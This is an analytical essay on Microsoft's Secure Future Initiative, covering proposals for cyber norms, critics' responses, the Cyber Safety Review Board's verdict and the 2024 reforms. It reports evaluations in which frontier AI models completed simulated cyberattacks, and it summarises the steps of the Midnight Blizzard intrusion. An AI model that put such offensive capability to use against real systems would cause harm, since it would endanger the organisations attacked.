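That report describes attackers who, once inside a network, can find passwords and steal data in minutes instead of days. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of incidents that began with an attack on a public-facing application rose from 15 to 24 percent, and the share that began with phishing rose from 7 to 23 percent. AI may explain part of both increases, but the figures don't measure how much. Many of the weaknesses are old. Microsoft wrote of identity systems that "most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI".

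Microsoft (2026) now counts more than 165 trillion signals a day, two and a half times Smith's figure.

British government bodies have reached similar conclusions about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it. Two of the models soon completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company without human help, according to Microsoft's summary (2026) of its report for security chiefs. The UK AI Security Institute independently found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack that would take a person about 20 hours.

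Microsoft's simulated company had no defenders, so the test shows what the models can do against a passive target. In real attacks, Microsoft still saw little AI-directed activity, and people usually guided complex intrusions. The first documented automated ransomware attack came in July 2026.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, because defenders could not yet use it as freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that advances in frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation.

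*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the best independent evidence for Smith's side. Project Glasswing gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities. Mosk, a London academic, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The US firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

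But the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. Fixing some of those flaws may have prevented later attacks, but the study found no drop in attacks so far.

Mosk's findings and the NCSC's warnings can both be right. Mosk studied large firms that had the model before most attackers did and had engineers to fix what it found. An ordinary organisation has to wait for a patch and then install it. Until it does, attackers can study the patch to learn what the flaw was, and Microsoft reports that AI makes this faster. Smith was right that AI would make defenders much more productive, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that it gives them a lasting advantage, especially those slow to install updates.

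### From a convention to public commitments

Smith's third pillar returned to an idea he had been promoting for six years. In *The Need for a Digital Geneva Convention*, a speech at a security conference in San Francisco, Smith (2017) noted that the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime and called for a new convention to protect them on the internet in peacetime. By 2023 he thought the case was "stronger than ever", but he no longer asked for a single treaty.

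| | 2017 speech | 2023 post |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A global convention | Broad public commitments by states |
| Who identifies attackers | An independent agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency | Governments, acting together |
| Software vulnerabilities | States should not stockpile them | States should not plant them in critical infrastructure |
| Cloud services | No special status | Critical infrastructure, with protection under international law |
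| Technology companies | A joint pledge to defend all customers and help attack none | Advocacy and support by Microsoft's teams |

The new version is easier for states to accept because they don't have to negotiate a treaty or submit to an agency, but it is also easier to ignore. An independent agency could have named an attacker even when governments preferred not to, whereas joint attribution requires several governments to agree. The new version also omits the request that states not stockpile vulnerabilities. A state could secretly collect flaws in Microsoft's products without breaking any of the 2023 commitments, as long as it did not use them against the protected targets.

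### What states have done since 2023

By 2025, a Microsoft paper described the company's work on norms as complementing the Secure Future Initiative, which it said "focuses on improving Microsoft's own security posture". Smith had presented this work as one of the initiative's three parts, but it had since become a separate activity. Most of the record below comes from that paper, so it is Microsoft's account of its own diplomacy.

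Smith asked all states to promise publicly not to plant software vulnerabilities in the networks of critical infrastructure providers, such as those supplying energy, water, food and medical care. He had in mind intrusions that collect no useful secrets but would let a state cause damage in a future crisis. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 nations had already agreed on voluntary norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure. Smith's request goes further because it also covers planting vulnerabilities that have not yet caused damage.

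States have not drawn that line. A UN working group on digital security finished its work in July 2025, and a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism is to continue the talks. Microsoft took part in the working group through the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of more than 160 technology companies. Microsoft welcomed the consensus but called the provisions on international law weak. It also supports the Red Cross's Digital Emblem, a machine-readable sign that marks medical and humanitarian systems as protected but cannot stop an attacker who ignores it. In 2026 Microsoft was still reporting that states were entering critical infrastructure to prepare for later attacks.

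Smith's post also called on states to stop people on their territory from attacking critical infrastructure for criminal purposes. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention that binds only the states that ratify it. Those states must outlaw attacks on computer systems and claim jurisdiction over attacks committed on their territory. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that some states still served as "safe havens" for ransomware groups, and argued that the worst attacks on civilian infrastructure could be crimes against humanity. Research by its partners at Foreign Policy Analytics found that ransomware attacks had increased nearly fivefold in five years.

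**Cloud services.** Smith wanted states to recognise cloud services as critical infrastructure and to make three related commitments:

- not to carry out, or allow from their territory, operations that compromise the security, integrity or confidentiality of cloud services
- not to compromise the security of cloud services indiscriminately for espionage
- to design their cyber operations so that they avoid imposing costs on anyone who is not the target

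The first two norms are not fully consistent. The first prohibits any breach of a cloud service's confidentiality, but the second covers only indiscriminate espionage, which implies that targeted espionage is acceptable. Storm-0558 plainly broke the first norm, but it is less clear that it broke the second, because the group chose few targets. A government that spies through cloud services would have little reason to accept the first, stricter norm.

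Microsoft's policy paper does not mention the request to treat cloud services as critical infrastructure, or any state's agreement to it. The closest topic it covers is a series of discussions with American University about where legitimate intelligence gathering ends and harmful espionage begins. The clearest agreement it reports is that 27 governments had endorsed the Pall Mall Code of Practice, a voluntary code for states on commercial hacking tools, a subject Smith had not raised.

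Finally, Smith asked governments to name the states behind attacks, publicly and together, so that those states would face consequences. In 2025 Microsoft itself publicly linked one group to Russia and another to China. It also welcomed a NATO statement of solidarity and condemnation, which is closer to what Smith wanted, but said that more had to be done to impose consequences on the attackers. It was supporting research on how to deter them at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. A year later Microsoft (2026) was still asking governments for "clearer rules" and "credible accountability".

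## How the press and security specialists received the announcement

Most reporters treated the initiative as a response to Microsoft's own failures, although Smith had presented it as a response to faster and more sophisticated attackers. WIRED called it "damage control" in its headline, and SecurityWeek opened with "It's deja vu all over again at Microsoft" because the launch resembled Trustworthy Computing. Slashdot's *Microsoft Overhauling Its Software Security After Major Azure Cloud Attacks* reproduces a passage in which The Verge concluded that "something had to give" after the SolarWinds attack, a 2021 attack on the email servers of 30,000 organisations and the Storm-0558 intrusion.

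The Stack's *Microsoft vows dramatic software security overhaul* noted that the promise on signing keys came "belatedly". It also listed other lapses, including the exposure of 38 terabytes of data by Microsoft's AI researchers. Runtime's *Microsoft gets serious about security. Again* judged that the company's security record had fallen behind those of Amazon Web Services, Google and Apple. A Bloomberg report, reprinted as Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Vows to Revamp Security Products After Repeated Hacks* (2023), pointed out that Microsoft had also become the biggest provider of security products, a business worth about $20 billion a year.

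The engineering plans were better received. WIRED considered them the most tangible part of the initiative. Uren (2023), in *Microsoft Should Look to the Past for Its Security Future*, found them the most promising part, though his criticism of the rest was the sharpest published. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys software flaws from researchers and reports them to the makers, said in TechTarget's *Microsoft launches Secure Future Initiative to bolster security* that the launch could prove as significant as the Gates memo of 2002. He especially liked the inclusion of vulnerability response.

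Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Cybersecurity Dive that Microsoft's announcements have "an enormous ripple effect" because it has so many customers and partners. He also saw "a clear marketing element". Microsoft could still mean its promises if it had a commercial motive. Rob Helm, an analyst quoted by Foley, said Gates acted in 2002 because security problems were slowing PC sales. Helm thought customers under constant attack might now be putting off new cloud services in the same way.

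### Whether the cause was the attackers or Microsoft

Uren, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, agreed that attacks were growing in speed and scale, but he thought Microsoft needed reform because it had been making "unacceptably vulnerable products". He blamed a culture that did not value security enough. He pointed to Microsoft's own account of the Storm-0558 intrusion, which he thought showed a series of decisions that a security-conscious company would not have made. Part of that account was wrong, but this hardly weakens his case, because the CSRB later found worse decisions, such as the one to stop replacing consumer keys.

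Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it was facing "a step change" in how large, fast and sophisticated attacks were, and that it had been working towards these measures for some time. Bell later said in ArcaMax's *Microsoft, beset by hacks, grapples with problem years in the making* that attackers had become very good at building on each success, and that the onslaught had made executives "step back for a moment". Techzine's *Microsoft wants to improve its security but thinks politicians should do more* added that hackers like Microsoft's products because one flaw can give them access to so many organisations. These points help to explain why Microsoft faces so many attacks, but not why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

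The Cyber Safety Review Board applied a better test by comparing Microsoft's response with what other cloud companies did about the same attackers. Industry researchers link the group, Storm-0558, to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than twenty other companies. Google then rebuilt its identity system. Wherever possible, the system now records each login credential in a database when issuing it and later checks for that record, which a forged credential lacks even if its signature is valid.

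Amazon's cloud service doesn't use tokens of this kind. It derives narrow signing keys from each user's own key, and each signed request authorises only one specific action. Oracle requires every tenant to have its own pair of keys, so a stolen key would not give access to other tenants' data.

The Board relied on what the three companies said about themselves and did not show that their systems are secure in general. But it did establish that workable defences existed and that competitors were using them, so Uren's argument is the stronger one.

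### What Microsoft would give up

Uren's other main complaint was that neither Smith nor Bell mentioned anything Microsoft would give up for security. Gates had told all staff to choose security over new features, whereas Bell told his engineers that not all of them would be "deeply involved", which Uren called a "lukewarm call to arms". Uren asked whether Microsoft expected to improve security through extra engineering work alone, without changing its priorities.

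SecurityWeek did see a similarity to Gates in Bell's line that "the first priority is security by default", but the rest of Bell's email supports Uren. Bell expected the changes to serve Microsoft's business goals and increase its "speed of innovation", and he wanted software to correct faulty settings without interrupting a service. He also credited earlier security work with creating "an embedded security culture across our company", so he evidently did not think the culture needed repair. Even the line from the Gates memo that CRN attributed to Bell is a warning about losing customers, not the instruction to put security first.

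Continuous automated checks can reduce the conflict between speed and security but will not always eliminate it. Paul Schnackenburg, an IT consultant in Australia, imagined a manager who has to delay a feature for two months to fix its security problems while a competitor releases its own version. He doubted that Microsoft would reward the manager for waiting.

Schnackenburg argues in Virtualization Review's *A Look at Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* that Microsoft should have launched a "Secure Culture Initiative" instead. One of his two main complaints about the presentation was that Nadella was "nowhere to be seen", whereas Gates had written to the whole company himself. Bell does name Nadella first among the executives who had thought about the plans, but Nadella did not sign the email.

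Schnackenburg also dismissed most of the launch as "marketing word salad" and said it gave customers too little they could measure. This is a little harsh, since a few of Bell's promises included numbers.

Schnackenburg found more substance in a separate blog post and a conference talk about the new system for signing keys, and wished that Microsoft had given it more prominence. Microsoft's director of identity security described the keys' 30-day life as a compromise between security and performance. Schnackenburg concluded that an attack like Storm-0558's could never happen again, which was too confident while nobody knew how the group had stolen the key. He had better reason to ask what other weaknesses remained, since Microsoft's own test hackers had apparently not caught this one.

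### AI, on-premises software and norms

Michael Cherry, a colleague of Helm's, asked in Foley's article what had become of Trustworthy Computing and, if Microsoft was still following it, which part was not working. He suspected that the constant updates behind Microsoft's subscription business had made its product teams less disciplined. He advised the company to return quietly to the old principles and wait until it had "the fundamentals down pat before adding AI". Schnackenburg likewise thought AI was not yet reliable enough to be one of the initiative's pillars, and Uren called AI a worthwhile experiment but no substitute for commitment.

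Microsoft could do both at once, with one team working on AI while another replaced signing keys. AI has since proved so good at finding software flaws that waiting would have been harmful. Cherry was still right about what was most urgent, because replacing old keys and checking tokens properly would have stopped Storm-0558 without any AI.

Childs worried that the promise of faster repairs seemed to cover only the cloud. Many organisations still run Microsoft software on their own servers, and attackers like to target it. He recalled that vulnerability response had "take[n] a hit" in 2014, when Microsoft disbanded its Trustworthy Computing group. Microsoft has a practical reason to treat the cloud separately, since it can repair its own services directly but relies on customers to install patches on their servers. But it controls how long it takes to produce a patch, and it could have promised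 to cut that time as well.

The critics liked Smith's third pillar least:

- **Uren** found some of the proposals sensible, others naive and some "self-serving", and gave the protection of cloud services under international law as an example. He doubted that any of them would significantly change how attackers behave, and thought Microsoft should treat lobbying as a second- or third-order matter.
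- **Schnackenburg** wrote that hostile states and criminals "don't care a hoot about norms". Ransomware gangs attack hospitals because hospitals are more likely to pay. He added that the United States and its allies hack other countries too.
- **Techzine** thought the launch was mostly about holding politicians responsible, perhaps in response to their criticism of Microsoft.

Techzine's complaint is the weakest, because Smith wrote plainly that technology companies need to do more, and most of his post is about Microsoft's own plans. The objection that attackers ignore norms is stronger, but a norm can be useful even when states break it, because it gives other governments an agreed reason to respond. Smith's case depends on whether they do respond, and he conceded that they had not done enough. Uren's charge of self-interest is hard to answer, since Microsoft would benefit commercially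 from legal protection for cloud services, although its customers would benefit too.

### The Midnight Blizzard intrusion

Within weeks of the launch, another group of state hackers, Midnight Blizzard, was inside Microsoft's network. The US and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. According to Microsoft (2024), the attack began in late November 2023, and the company detected it on 12 January 2024.

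Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard*, a guide for other possible victims, explains how the group got from a test account to executives' email:

1. The group tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts. It sent the attempts through ordinary home internet connections, which made them hard to spot. One password worked, on an old test account without MFA.
2. From that account, the group took over an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate network.
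3. It created more applications of its own, and a new user account to approve their access.
4. It used the old application to give them a role that opens mailboxes in Exchange Online.

The group then copied emails and attachments from senior leaders and from security and legal staff. It was at first looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft initially reported no evidence that the group had reached source code, but in March it disclosed that the group had accessed some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems.

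Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (2024) asks how a test account could have access to executives' email, and why it had no two-factor authentication. The account got access through the old application, but that does not explain why the application still had such extensive rights. Microsoft said its current policy would have required MFA if the team had set up the tenant in 2024, but it had evidently not applied that policy to the old tenant. The Stack had already remarked in November 2023 that Bell's promise to apply the baseline controls to all internal tenants was an admission that Microsoft had not yet done so.

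The intrusion undermines the claim that sophisticated attackers were the main reason for reform. Midnight Blizzard hid its tracks skilfully, but it got in by guessing a password. The intrusion does not prove that the initiative had failed, since Microsoft could not have secured all its old systems in a few weeks, and if anything, Bell had chosen the right problem.

It also led Microsoft to promise in January to apply its current security standards to its old systems immediately, "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes". Microsoft said it had announced this shift in the balance between security and business risk with the initiative, but neither Bell's email nor Smith's post, as they now stand, mentions it.

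### The Board's verdict

In spring 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board agreed with Uren about Microsoft's culture. It found that the company had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management" and that its security culture needed an overhaul. The Board's seven reasons included the avoidable errors that let Storm-0558 in, the better controls at other cloud companies, the fact that a customer noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Microsoft's uncorrected account of the key theft. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors in that account were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause could not judge their own risk.

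Two of the Board's seven reasons are weaker than the others. One is the Midnight Blizzard attack, which was outside the Board's remit and which it had not investigated. The other is the importance of Microsoft's products, which is a reason to expect more of the company but is not evidence about its culture. The Board's case depends on the pattern of failings, as it acknowledged when it wrote that any one of them "might be understandable".

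The Board also quoted the Gates memo and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, had urged the company to recapture that ethos in early 2023, months before the Storm-0558 intrusion. The Board mentioned the initiative only briefly, noting that it was aware of the programme and of recent changes in Microsoft's security leadership, but did not assess whether Bell's promises were adequate. It wanted the chief executive and the board of directors to oversee the work directly, publish a plan with specific timelines and hold leaders at every level accountable. It also recommended that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until it had made substantial security improvements.

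### What Microsoft changed in May 2024

On 3 May Microsoft announced a much larger version of the initiative. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, Nadella wrote to every employee himself, as Gates had done. He told them that when security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security." He said this might mean putting security ahead of new features and continued support for old systems. Uren had noted the lack of such an instruction in November, and Schnackenburg had noted Nadella's absence.

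Nadella's rule was still less than the Board had suggested. It applies when an employee recognises a conflict, and it depends on that employee to act. The Board had raised the possibility of holding back features across the company until security improved, which would not depend on thousands of separate decisions.

Microsoft's *Security above all else*, Bell's post of the same day, replaced the three engineering areas with six: identities and secrets, tenants and production systems, networks, engineering systems, threat detection, and response to vulnerabilities. New deputy security chiefs would oversee the work alongside the engineering teams. Senior executives would review progress every week, and the board every quarter. Part of the senior leadership's pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones, though neither Bell nor Nadella said how much. Bell also reported that Microsoft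 now enforced MFA by default in more than a million of its own tenants. The account that Midnight Blizzard had used lacked MFA.

Smith went further before a House committee in June. In his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report "without equivocation or hesitation". He wrote that Nadella had personally taken overall accountability for security and considered the work on security culture more important than the company's work on AI. Microsoft had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative, added 1,600 security engineers that financial year and planned to add another 800 in the next. These figures measure effort but cannot show whether a manager under pressure would now delay a product.

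Smith also gave a different reason for the launch than he had in his November post. He now wrote that Microsoft had started the initiative to act on shortcomings it had found in itself after the Storm-0558 intrusion. That comes close to conceding Uren's diagnosis, although Smith still wrote at length about the attackers and described "constant combat in cyberspace".

Microsoft only partly met Schnackenburg's demand for measurable detail. Bell's May list has 28 actions, 18 of them with a target of 100 percent, but none has a date, even though the Board had asked for specific timelines. The earlier target of cutting the time to mitigate cloud vulnerabilities by 50 percent became a promise to "reduce" it, and only for high-severity flaws.

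That wording also doesn't address Childs's objection, because the commitment on repair times still covers only the cloud. The 28 actions come closer to what Cherry wanted, since they deal with fundamentals such as keys, old accounts and logs, and none mentions AI. However, Microsoft never agreed that its AI work should wait.

The list also contains nothing about international norms, but Smith raised the subject again before the committee, saying that attacks too often met no effective reprisal, partly because international law and norms were incomplete or poorly enforced. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reported that at the hearing he accepted responsibility at some points, deflected criticism at others, and called on the government to create "consequences" for state hackers.
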